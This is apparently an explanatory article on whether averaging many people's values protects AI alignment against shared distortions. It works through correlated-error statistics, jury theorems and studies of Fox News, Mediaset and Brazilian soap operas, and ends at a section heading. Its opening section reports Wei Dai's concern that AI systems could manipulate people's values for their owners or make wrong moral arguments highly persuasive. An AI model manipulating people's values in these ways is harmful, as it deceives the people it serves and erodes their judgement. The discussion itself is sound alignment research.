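# Shared influences on human values and the limits of averaging: media, recommender systems and AI persuasion

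## Averaging many people's values, and what it is meant to cure

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that act on the values and wishes of the people they serve, whom researchers call the system's principals. A principal can be a poor guide because human values are open to influence, and some influences change them through a process the person would reject if they understood it. Such a change is called value corruption, although people disagree about where corruption ends and learning begins. One proposed protection is to have an AI serve the combined values of many people, so that their individual distortions cancel out. This works only to the extent that the distortions are independent. A television network, a recommender system (the software that picks the next video or post on a platform) or a single AI model talking with millions of people could push all their values in the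 same direction, and the average would shift too.

### Why principals may be unsafe guides

Much work on alignment assumes that people can reliably correct a machine that goes wrong. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people probably share the machines' faults. A machine-learning system often gives nonsense on cases unlike those it was trained on, which engineers attribute to distributional shift. Someone who studies the system can also construct adversarial examples, inputs with small and often invisible changes that produce a confident wrong answer. Dai argued that human moral judgement also formed on a narrow range of cases, and that people probably behave sensibly in only a small part of the situations that could arise.

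He gave the case of a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident. Gut feeling about killing gives little guidance on whether the player may shut it down, whether it helps to save the game first if she never means to resume it, or whether it matters that an identical copy is running on the same machine. A rule of never shutting the game down isn't safe either, since the computer might do far more good running something else.

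Dai described two problems that follow. In one, an AI that is trying to help corrupts people's values by accident. It might give them power, or put them in strange situations, faster than their moral thinking can keep up. It might invent pleasures that affect people as video games and social media do now, but more strongly. More subtly, an AI that tries out options to learn what a person likes best is searching for whatever wins the strongest approval, and a long enough search will find adversarial examples for that person's values as well as their real preferences. If asked for moral advice, such a system might produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

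The other problem is deliberate manipulation of people's values. Where many AIs serve many owners, each owner has a reason to use their AI to bend other people's values in their own favour, even if the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought attack was easier than defence. An attacker can easily measure whether the target has accepted the new value or begun to act in the attacker's interest, and machine learning does well with goals of that kind. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop the conversations through which a person's morals develop. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of brief comments, Dai suggests that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what makes philosophical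 reasoning sound, and that this may take decades.

People have some protection against manipulation. They can use explicit reasoning to correct a mistaken intuition, and intuition to reject bad reasoning, as when a grand theory of society recommends killing a whole class of people and they feel that this is wrong. Dai accepted that the two check each other, and thought the check might often hold against manipulation by other humans, though he counted Nazism and cults among the cases where it had failed. He worried that reasoning and intuition can err in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what he already wants to believe, and that a much stronger persuader would exploit this. This is all argument by analogy. Dai had no measurements, and has asked for research on how large the problem is.

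### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal to draw on all of humanity is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in each other's company. In its simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so a helper who cares about what Fred wants will not just hand him A. The AI would make the same sort of correction, though a far longer one, for every living person, and act where the results agree. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who share it, so a weak and confused preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and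 clear one in 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than steering the world towards one particular outcome. According to Arbital's reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, CEV is much too hard a target for anyone's first attempt at such an AI. Writers with rival definitions of human values still start from it, as in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*.

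Yudkowsky argued for including everybody on the grounds that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and Arbital adds that people who would otherwise fight over the machine might agree to this in advance. These reasons have little to do with error, which extrapolating each person's values is supposed to remove. But requiring agreement also limits the effect of some errors. If one person has a warped value, or many people have values warped in different ways, no agreement forms and the AI leaves the matter alone. A distortion that everyone shares looks like agreement, so only the extrapolation is left to remove it. Yudkowsky did foresee that some social influences, such as trash-talk television, should not count. He left the choice of which ones to the extrapolated people themselves, but their extrapolation starts from the minds people have now.

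### The dilution argument

CEV is a distant ideal, but a simpler idea, dilution by aggregation, applies to modest systems. The idea is that if you combine enough people's views, their individual errors cancel out. Suppose ten people say, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much weight a government should give to people not yet born. With full understanding and no pressure from others, each would say 40, but all ten have been misled in some way. One belongs to a sect that expects the world to end next year, another has just watched a frightening film about the climate, and so on. Their answers are 70, 12, 62, 15, 55, 28, 49, 26, 58 and 30. A typical answer is off by about 18 points and the closest is off by 9, but the average is 40.5.

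Averaging doesn't require anyone to find out which people's values have been distorted, or to settle what corruption is, so it avoids the defender's hardest task in Dai's second problem. If the ten people's undistorted answers differ, the average will still land near the average of those answers. Averaging also makes an attack harder. Someone who shifts one of the ten by 50 points moves the average by 5, but the same shift in one person among a million moves it by only 0.00005 points. An attacker who can win over any individual would therefore still have to reach a large part of the population to move the average much.

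*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) traces the mathematics of this idea back to Condorcet in 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem covers yes-or-no questions with a correct answer. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote is more reliable than any single voter, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. In 1907, Francis Galton made a matching claim about averages of numerical guesses. For preferences, *Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato, 2013) showed that, under certain statistical conditions, one can often accurately estimate the total welfare of a large population from very noisy data about what individuals want. AI researchers have also used the idea directly. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) analyses a scheme in which a system predicts how each voter would rank the options and applies a voting rule to the predictions.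 Because the predictions are noisy, one criterion for the voting rule is how robust it is to noise.

In these last two cases, the noise is in the data about people's preferences. The dilution argument must also treat a corrupted value as a noisy reading of the value the person would otherwise hold. But a convert to a cult holds his new values sincerely. Treating them as a noisy reading makes sense only if there is some fact about what he would have valued without the cult.

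The protection also depends on how the AI combines people's values. An average limits how much any one person can change the result, but other rules may not. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one such rule, in which representatives of everyone's values bargain and, if they fail to agree, a random person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The fallback is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else, slightly worse than nothing. The 99% would therefore do better to give the 1% the whole future in exchange for a promise of no hell, so this rule would not dilute the minority's distorted values.

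### The premise of independence

Even with a plain average, the example with ten people assumes that the ten errors were unrelated. If every error stayed the same size but pointed upward, as might happen if all ten people had watched the same film, the average would be 58.3, and the group would be exactly as wrong as its typical member. Averaging a million people with errors like these would do no better, as a short formula for the variance of an average shows.

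Pivato calls the assumption of independent errors "obviously unrealistic", because people rely on common sources of information and influence one another in discussion. He reports a 2004 result by Dietrich and List that if all voters draw on the same few unreliable sources, a huge electorate is no more reliable than those sources. But his own theorem shows that a large population can still find the right answer despite a good deal of correlation, provided the average correlation between voters becomes small as the population grows. Discussion does no lasting damage either, provided no participant is too influential. Mistakes shared within millions of married couples would therefore do little harm, but mistakes spread by one source to every household could do a lot.

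Adversarial examples built to fool one image classifier tend to fool others with a different internal design, so a vote among several classifiers is a weak defence. Similarly, if human minds share weak points, one well-made message could work on most people. An attacker would then need to control only one channel that reaches them, instead of persuading half a population one person at a time.

Some shared distortions may be far older than any media channel. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the claim that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that debunks them, meaning that their origin removes the reason to trust them. They add that humanity's moral record suggests an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. If the evolutionary claim is right, averaging the values of any number of people would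 not remove the distortion.

### Values, attitudes and opinions

Whether any modern influence moves people together is an empirical question, and the evidence comes mostly from one kind of measurement. A value is a lasting standard that a person applies across many situations to judge what is worth wanting or doing, such as fairness or loyalty. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a party, a policy or a minority group. An opinion is the answer someone gives to a specific question at a specific time. In Fred's story, his wish for the diamond plays the part of a value, and "I want box A" is an opinion. If he learns that the diamond is in another box, his opinion changes at once but his wish stays the same.

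Most persuasion experiments ask people for their attitude to an issue before and after a message, or compare people who saw the message with people who did not. When support for a carbon tax rises by a few points, the participants may have come to care more about the climate, or they may have learned something about taxes. Values change more slowly, over years and often from one generation to the next, so a twenty-minute experiment can't track them, and a shift in attitudes doesn't prove value corruption. Attitudes still matter for the averaging proposal, because an AI that tries to learn what its principals want will rely mostly on their choices, ratings and stated views. Persuasion that changes these also changes what the AI takes their values to be, even if the values themselves stay the same.

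### A common shift is different from convergence

A shared influence can change a population in two ways, which writers often confuse. In a common shift, many people's views move in the same direction. In convergence, or homogenization, the differences between people shrink. The ten original answers, for example, run from 12 to 70. If everyone moves up five points, the answers run from 17 to 75 and the differences between people stay the same. If everyone instead moves halfway towards the group's average, the range shrinks by half and the average doesn't change.

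| Ten people's answers | Average | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 40.5 | 58 |
| Everyone moves up five points | 45.5 | 58 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 40.5 | 29 |

An AI that serves the average goes wrong in the second row but not in the third. A researcher who measured only how much people differ would conclude the opposite, finding no change in the second row and a large loss of diversity in the third. Real influences can shift the average and reduce diversity at the same time. Convergence also does harm of its own, since a population with few dissenters has fewer people who might notice that the average has drifted.

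## How shared errors survive averaging

When many people's values go into an average, the parts of their errors that differ from person to person tend to cancel, and the part they have in common remains. A small model shows how much remains. Write the value that person i reports as

xᵢ = vᵢ + bᵢz + eᵢ

Here vᵢ is the person's true value, meaning what they would report if nothing had distorted their views. The shared influence is z, a number that gives its strength and direction, such as the slant of a television channel. The person's susceptibility, bᵢ, is how far one unit of that influence moves them. It is zero for someone who never watches the channel and negative for someone who reacts against it. The private error eᵢ covers whatever distorts this person's answer and nobody else's. The average over n people is

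x̄ = v̄ + b̄z + ē

where a bar means the average over everyone. The target is v̄, so the error is b̄z + ē. If the private errors are independent and lean neither up nor down, ē shrinks in proportion to the square root of n. Nothing in b̄z depends on n. If a channel raises its viewers' answers by 10 points and three people in ten watch it, the average rises by 3 points in a town of a thousand people and by 3 points in a world of 8 billion. The people who don't watch do dilute the effect, but adding more people in the same proportions doesn't dilute it any further.

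In this model, each person's error is the distance from their own true value, so people can disagree without anyone being in error. They can also agree without sharing an error. Pivato points out that two voters who are always right will always vote alike, but the covariance of their errors (a measure of how much the errors tend to go in the same direction) is zero because neither makes any.

### The effective number of people

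To see how population size matters, suppose everyone is equally susceptible, with bᵢ = 1, and nobody knows beforehand which way the shared influence z will push. Both z and the private errors then vary around zero. The variance of a person's error, σ², is its average squared size. It equals the variance of z plus the variance of the private error, and the error correlation ρ is the fraction of σ² that comes from z. Two people's errors share only z, so their covariance is the variance of z, which is ρσ².

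The variance of a sum of n errors is the total of the covariances over all pairs of people, counting each person's pairing with themselves. There are n such self-pairings, each contributing σ², and n(n − 1) pairings of different people, each contributing ρσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

Variance of the average error = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

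When errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and the variance of the average is σ²/n, which is why people usually trust large samples. If ρ is positive, the variance is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. The (1 − ρ)/n term shrinks toward zero as the population grows, but ρ stays the same, so the typical error of the average never falls below σ√ρ.

The effective number of people is the number of independent people whose average would be equally reliable. An average of m independent people has variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the expression above gives

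m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Take errors with a typical size of 20 points, an error correlation of 0.01 and 8 billion people. The average is then as reliable as one taken over about 100 independent people. Its typical error is about 2 points, where independent errors would have left 0.0002.

| People averaged | Typical error, ρ = 0 | Typical error, ρ = 0.01 | Typical error, ρ = 0.1 |
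|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

At a weak correlation of 0.01, the shared influence typically moves each person by 2 points, and private errors of about 20 points hide it almost completely. In a group of ten, it raises the typical error of the average only from 6.3 to 6.6 points, so an experimenter who tested averaging on small groups could easily conclude that it works as well as theory predicts. The shared error dominates only once averaging has removed nearly all the private error, which happens in the very large populations where people would most expect averaging to be safe.

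*Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how groups of fallible problem-solvers reach reliable answers, derives the same formula for the effective number of independent voters in a committee whose members' votes correlate. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of votes going to the right answer varies about as much in a committee of a thousand as it would among ten independent voters, so adding one more member makes almost no difference.

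The formula is optimistic about the error for two reasons. First, it gives a typical error over many possible histories, in some of which the influence pushes answers up and in others down. When someone chooses the direction, as a propagandist does, z no longer varies around zero, and the average has a bias of b̄z that a variance formula leaves out. Second, researchers cannot estimate ρ from the answers people give at one moment, because a common shift leaves the spread of answers unchanged. Someone with all 8 billion answers could compute the margin of error from that spread in the usual way and get a tiny fraction of a point, even though the average was 2 points off.

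### Majority voting with a shared source

Many ways of combining people's views count votes instead of averaging numbers. Condorcet's jury theorem is the standard reason to expect large votes to be reliable. If each voter is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%, approaching 100% as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if voters are right only 51% of the time but still independent, a majority of 100,000 would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since it would make any modern democracy practically infallible on yes-or-no questions.

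The theorem assumes there is a correct answer for voters to find, and for values it may be unclear what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a version that suits this question better. Each voter judges, perhaps wrongly, which option is best for themselves, and the correct collective answer is the option that really is best for most voters. In the terms of the model above, a vote is an error when it goes against what the voter's own undistorted values would favour. The conclusion that large majorities do well still depends on competent voters and some form of independence.

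Suppose a shared source occasionally misleads the voters. In nine cases out of ten, each voter has a 60% chance of being right, as before. In the tenth, a false report that everybody has seen cuts this to 40%. Overall, a single voter is now right 58% of the time, a majority of 11 about 70% and a majority of 101 about 88%. As the group grows, the figure approaches 90%, because a large majority is almost certainly right without the false report and almost certainly wrong with it. When the report is present, larger groups do worse, as a single voter has a 40% chance of being right and a majority of 101 has about 2%.

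The ceiling in this example arises because the shared source pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. The correlation between voters is only about 0.015, so ρ alone doesn't explain it. *Odds Law* proves that majority voting has an error rate that extra voters can't remove if and only if shared circumstances can push the whole group below chance. If the false report had cut the voters' accuracy to 52% instead of 40%, the majority would still approach certainty as voters were added, though it would need more of them. With 10,000 voters, it would be right more than 99.9% of the time even in cases with the false report.

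When a shared influence shifts everyone's views by the same amount, the average moves by that amount, but a majority decision reverses only if the shift carries support across one half. A slight influence can therefore change the outcome when people are almost evenly divided, while a lopsided majority can withstand quite a strong one.

In a model of an opinion leader, which the Stanford Encyclopedia traces to Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), a small influence is enough for a shared error to survive averaging. Each voter copies the leader's vote with some probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 60% of the time. If voters copy with a probability of 10%, an average of 54% of votes are right even when the leader is wrong (0.9 × 0.6), so the majority of a large electorate is still right. If they copy with a probability of 20%, only 48% of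 votes are right when the leader is wrong (0.8 × 0.6), so the majority goes wrong whenever the leader does. An electorate of millions is then right 60% of the time, the same as the leader. The leader decides the outcome once voters copy more than one-sixth of the time, even if almost five-sixths of votes are still independent.

When everyone votes on the same information, adding voters doesn't make the result more accurate. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an example in which the better of two candidates has the same chance of winning as of getting any one person's vote, however many people vote. Changing the voting rule doesn't help in such a case, because no rule can improve the information the voters receive.

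### Common causes without contact

Experiments on social influence in crowds have found that people can pass errors to one another, but preventing communication doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a government that asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is imminent, and prevents them from communicating. All the economists read the same public figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. They may also share an assumption about how the prices of certain financial contracts move together. If one economist wrongly predicts growth, the evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too. Their errors could also be correlated because of something unrelated to the evidence, such as bad weather that gives everyone a headache.

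The economists' judgements are independent only in a weaker sense. If we hold fixed every common cause, meaning the particular figures, theories and weather they share, one economist's error gives no information about another's. Dietrich and Spiekermann take this idea from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that when events are correlated without affecting one another, common causes explain the correlation.

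Holding all the evidence fixed, as well as the right answer, makes voters' errors independent but undermines the competence premise, because some possible bodies of evidence would mislead most voters. If we hold fixed only the right answer, it is plausible that most voters will get it right, but the independence premise fails because their shared evidence still correlates their errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the two premises are almost never justified together.

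Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem has weaker assumptions. Voters must be independent given the common causes, and circumstances that help voters must be at least as common as circumstances that mislead them to the same degree. For instance, cases in which 60% of voters are right must be at least as common as cases in which 40% are. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a limit below certainty. The limit is the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If circumstances are helpful in 80% of cases, neutral in 10% and misleading in 10%, a very large electorate will be right about 85% of the time.

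This result is fairly hopeful, but it depends on misleading cases being the less common ones. That assumption is reasonable for economists reading official figures, but less safe where somebody profits from misleading people. If a campaigner can make the shared circumstances misleading in six cases out of ten, and voters are right 40% of the time in those cases and 60% in the rest, a single voter is right 48% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right only 40% of the time, so adding people makes the decision worse.

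### How much correlation a large group can bear

Other theorems concern the amount of correlation between votes. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Krishna Ladha worked out in 1992 the conditions, based on voters' average competence and overall dependence, under which a majority still outperforms the average voter when votes are correlated. Strong positive correlation can keep a majority from becoming almost certain to be right, however many people vote. Pivato reports that Ladha's 1992 paper also showed that majorities do approach certainty if the average covariance between voters is small enough. Ladha and Sven Berg each later studied models in which opinions spread by contagion. In one of these, where each opinion makes the next more likely to match it, the group remains more reliable than an individual but never becomes infallible.

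Pivato's theorem, described earlier, extends the condition on average covariance to many other rules, including the plain average and the median. The variance formula shows why the condition concerns the average over all pairs. If people's errors have equal variance, the formula holds even when correlations differ from pair to pair, with ρ as their average. Suppose the world consists of separate circles of 151 people, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of any two people in the same circle and none between circles. Each person's errors are then correlated with those of 150 others, so the effective number is 8 billion divided by 1 + 150 × 0.5, or about 105 million. If instead the errors of every two people in the world had a correlation of 0.01, fifty times weaker, the effective number would be about 100.

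Pivato shows that, in social networks where only direct contacts have correlated errors, the errors average out as the population grows if the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. A few people can still have enormous numbers of contacts, as long as the average meets this condition. A broadcaster that reaches a fixed share of the population breaks the condition. If 30% of people follow it, 9% of all possible pairs of people have it in common, however large the population becomes.

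The theorem also requires each person's expected vote to point towards the right answer. An influence that could push people either way violates the covariance condition, because it keeps the average covariance from falling to zero. An influence with a fixed direction may leave the covariance small, but it violates the requirement on expected votes by making people's expected answers wrong. Averaging numerical estimates relies on a matching assumption, that the estimates are correct in expectation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as both essential and suspicious. The result still holds when independence is relaxed a good deal, but it depends on the estimates being unbiased.

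The average correlation between votes doesn't determine how reliable a majority vote is. Kaniovski (2008) studied juries whose members are equally competent. In one of his models, positive correlation makes the jury less reliable, and adding members can reduce its reliability further until the jury reaches a certain size, after which more members help. But he also found a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on the jury's reliability.

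### Medians and tests of agreement

The median, the middle answer when the answers are put in order, is less sensitive than the average to extreme answers from a few people. The ten answers in the earlier example run from 12 to 70, with an average of 40.5 and a median of 39.5. If someone persuades the person who said 70 to say 100, the average rises by 3 points and the median doesn't change. As long as fewer than half the answers are distorted, the median stays within the range of the undistorted ones, however extreme the distortion.

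That protection doesn't extend to a shift in everybody. Adding d points to every answer leaves the answers in the same order, so the same people stand in the middle, and the median rises by exactly d. With a shift of 5 points, the median of the ten answers goes from 39.5 to 44.5. Dropping the highest and lowest answers before averaging has the same weakness, since the average of the remaining eight goes from 40.4 to 45.4. The argument needs only one property. If a rule F satisfies

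F(x₁ + d, …, xₙ + d) = F(x₁, …, xₙ) + d

then a common shift of d moves its result by d. Averages, medians and trimmed averages all have this property, and so does the most common answer.

A rule that always moved the result halfway back to last year's figure would halve the effect of a shared distortion, but it would also halve the effect of everyone learning something true. Shared distortion and shared learning can produce identical answers, so no rule that uses only the answers can resist one and accept the other. A later section covers corrections for shared information, which need more than the answers.

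Using the median instead of the average gives partial protection against an influence that reaches only some people. Suppose that answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, on a scale with no upper limit, and that an influence raises the answers of a random 30% of people by 20 points. The average rises by 6 points and the median by about 5.7. If the influence raises those answers by 60 points instead, the average rises by 18 and the median by about 11. The median limits the effect of large shifts in a minority, but a moderate shift moves it almost as much as the average.

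When people grade on a coarse scale, the median can be right despite a small shared bias, as a majority vote can. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theorem by Michael Morreau (2021) about groups that grade something, for example as "beautiful", "neutral" or "ugly", and take the median grade as their verdict. A large group finds the true grade if each person's chances of grading too high and too low differ by less than their chance of being exactly right. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of being right, a 40% chance of grading too high and a 30% chance of grading too low. The difference is 10 points, so the median of a large group will be right. If a shared influence changes the chances of grading too high and too low to 55% and 15%, the difference grows to 40 points, and the median will be too high because more than half the grades are.

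A more cautious system might act only on values that nearly everyone holds. This filter removes private distortions very well. If each person independently has a 5% chance of acquiring a particular warped value, there is almost no chance that 90% of a large population will hold it. But if a common cause has given the value to 95% of people, it passes the filter. A filter that tests whether people's numerical answers are close together does no better. If answers between 38 and 46 all rise by 8 points, they are still just as close together, so they pass as easily as before. The agreement requirement in Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has the same weakness.

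Requiring 90% agreement stops some shared distortions that a majority vote would accept. If a source reaches 60% of people and converts them all to a warped value that hardly anyone else holds, the value falls short of 90%. But the same threshold can exclude sound values. If 95% of people hold a value and an influence leads one in ten of them to abandon it, support falls to 85.5%, below the threshold.

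### When a common cause does little harm

A shared influence may improve people's judgement. People who have all had a good education, or studied the same accurate evidence, may err in the same direction more often than before and still make smaller errors. Pivato cites work by David Estlund (1994) in which an opinion leader makes majority votes more reliable under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that discussion gives people more sources in common but usually makes them more likely to be right, although it can also spread misleading evidence. For the same reason, Dietrich and Spiekermann hold that discussion and education, which the classical theorem made seem unnecessary, may be crucial to how well large groups decide.

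Distorting influences can also cancel when people react to them in opposite directions. The shift in the average is b̄z, so it is zero if the average susceptibility b̄ is zero, even if every individual moves. If a campaign moves everyone above the average of the ten answers up by 10 points and everyone below it down by 10, the average stays at 40.5 and is as accurate as before. But the population has polarized, with the gap between the lowest and highest answers growing from 58 to 78. The two sides rarely balance exactly, however. If 55% of people move up by 10 points and 45% move down by 10, the average rises by 1 point. If half move up by 10 and half move down by 4, it rises by 3.

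*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* credits Ladha with a voting version of this result, in which negative dependence between groups raises the majority's accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed. Pivato lists ways a society might encourage errors that go in opposite directions, including varied ways of thinking, a free press that exposes people to opposing opinions, trials in which two sides argue against each other, and rival political parties. In his model, there can never be too much of this. He cautions, however, that members of a party tend to share errors, which might outweigh the benefit of opposition between parties.

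In a large population, two opposed camps can bring the average correlation between people's errors down to about zero, but not much lower. The variance of the average, σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), can't be negative, so the average correlation ρ can't be lower than −1/(n − 1). This limit is −1 for two people, whose errors can cancel perfectly, and about −0.000001 for a million people. Opposed camps in a large population therefore can't create enough negative correlation to offset a later influence that pushes everyone the same way.

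When distortions cancel, the average stays the same, but each person's answer is still distorted. In the polarized group of ten, each answer has moved 10 points, so an AI that served any one of these people would serve a distorted value. The average may also be a position that hardly anyone holds.

Having many independent sources also protects against shared errors. If 100 channels of equal size each have their own audience and a slant that typically moves viewers 10 points in a direction unrelated to the other channels' slants, the population's average typically shifts by only 1 point. The typical shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of channels and doesn't depend on the number of viewers. The result is the same if everyone follows all 100 channels and each has a hundredth of the influence it would have alone. This is the positive counterpart to Dietrich and List's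 result, mentioned earlier, that a huge electorate with a few unreliable sources is no more reliable than those sources.

Having many channels protects the average less when their audiences are unequal. The variance of the average shift is the variance of one channel's slant multiplied by the sum of the squared audience shares, which economists use to measure market concentration. With one channel that has half the audience and fifty that have 1% each, the sum is 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255. If a channel's typical slant is 10 points, the typical shift is then about 5 points, as it would be with four equal channels. Correlation between channels also weakens the protection, by the same formula that applies to people. Ten equally popular broadcasters or AI models whose slants have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones.

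## Evidence from radio, television and popular culture

In the model above, a shared influence moves the average by b̄z, its strength multiplied by people's average susceptibility to it. Radio and television are obvious candidates, but their effects are hard to measure because people choose what to watch and hear. In an American survey from 2000 and 2001, 37.5% of people who had watched Fox News in the previous week called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. The difference could arise because Fox made some of its viewers Republican or because Republicans preferred Fox.

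### How a channel's arrival becomes an experiment

Economists get round this problem by finding channels that reached some places earlier than others for reasons unrelated to residents' views. Access may depend on whether a hill blocks the signal or when a cable company signed its contract, almost as if it had been assigned at random. Researchers then compare how places with and without the channel changed over the same period. If Republican support rose by 3 points in towns without the channel and by 3.5 points in similar towns with it, the channel's effect is about half a point.

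The comparison fails if the channel went first to places that were already changing. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation for years before the channel existed, when it could not have had an effect. If they still find a difference, something other than the channel is causing it.

The result is the effect of being able to watch, averaged over everyone in a town, including those who never do. To get the effect on a viewer, researchers divide this average by the extra share of people who watch because the channel is available. The method can't measure the effect of a channel that arrived everywhere at once. It also underestimates the effect when people with the channel influence friends and relatives in places without it (spillover).

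### Fox News and American elections

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996, with political coverage to the right of the other main television networks. In most American towns, a single cable company decided which channels to carry and often had to drop one to add another. Each company made its own deal with Fox. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered Fox in 32.5% of the towns it served, but Adelphia, which had signed later, offered it in only 7.5%.

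DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared voting in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had Fox News by 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns with Fox than in similar towns without it. The same towns showed no such difference between 1988 and 1992, or between 1992 and 1996. Fox also raised the Republican vote for the Senate by 0.7 points, although it hardly covered most Senate races, so its influence seems to have gone beyond opinions of particular candidates.

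Viewers who know that a channel leans to the right can discount its praise of Republicans. If Fox News had influenced only people who hadn't yet noticed its slant, the effect should have faded as they noticed it. The effect was no smaller in 2004, which DellaVigna and Kaplan count as evidence against that explanation.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places the earlier study counted as lacking Fox in 2000 did have it on cable. With more accurate records, the earlier study's method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

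Martin and Yurukoglu used a different natural experiment, which still works after almost every town has the channel. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, such as 25, than when it has a high one, such as 65, and cable companies often numbered new channels in the order they arrived. Where Fox's number was one standard deviation lower, people watched about 2.5 more minutes of it a week. Among the people who watched more for this reason, the extra minutes raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points. Satellite subscribers, who all had the same national list of channels, didn't watch more Fox in places where its cable number was low, so cable companies probably hadn't given Fox low numbers where it was already popular.

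Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that channel numbers are only a way to measure Fox News's influence and account for little of it themselves. To estimate the whole effect, he and Martin built a model in which people choose what to watch and their politics then move towards those of the channels they watch. In the model, taking Fox News off cable would have lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because the channel's audience roughly doubled and its coverage became more conservative.

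The 2008 figure is somewhat suspect. Barack Obama won by about 7 points. By this estimate, he would have won by about 20 if the votes that Fox gained for his opponent had all gone to him instead. The estimate depends on how the model adds up small effects over several years, and there is no comparison group of Americans who spent those years without Fox.

### Entertainment and daily life

A television channel can change politics without broadcasting political content. Silvio Berlusconi built the Italian network Mediaset in the early 1980s, more than a decade before he ran for office, largely by taking over local stations. Its signal reached about half the population in 1985 and 98% by 1990. Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991, so people who received it early got several extra years of light entertainment and films.

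Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2018), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared towns whose TV signals differed because of the terrain between them and the transmitter. A typical difference in signal strength in 1985 raised the vote share of Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points in 1994. The effect was between 0.7 and 1.0 points in each of the next four elections and had disappeared by 2013. That year, the towns with early access gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a new party with a similarly populist style.

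The effect was close to 10 points among people who had first received Mediaset before the age of 10 or after 55, the groups that watched the most television. As adults, those exposed as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests, took less interest in politics and were less active in voluntary associations. Older viewers became attached to the network and later watched its news, which favoured Berlusconi. Durante and colleagues conclude that watching entertainment television early in life made the younger group more open to populist politicians in general.

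In Brazil, the average number of children per woman fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never adopted a policy of population control. During those years, Brazilians of all classes watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of the Globo network. In 115 of them, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one. Governments handed out broadcasting licences as political favours, so Globo reached different areas at different times for reasons unrelated to family size.

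La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, found that births fell only after Globo's signal arrived. The Inter-American Development Bank, where Chong and Duryea worked, puts the fall in a woman's yearly chance of giving birth at 0.6 percentage points, which is about 6% of the average chance and as large as the effect of two more years of schooling. The effect was greater among poorer and less educated women. It was also greater among women over 25, which suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later.

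The soap operas themselves seem to have mattered, not only television. Parents in areas with Globo more often named their children after characters in that year's soap operas. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that showed imported programmes, had no significant effect on births. La Ferrara and colleagues also found that births fell more among women close in age to that year's main characters.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, surveyed 180 villages in rural India from 2001 to 2003, during which 21 of them gained cable television. In those 21 villages, women reported more autonomy and had fewer children, and more girls attended school. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education. Villagers' attitudes shifted in a common direction and moved much closer to urban ones.

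### Which outcomes come closest to values

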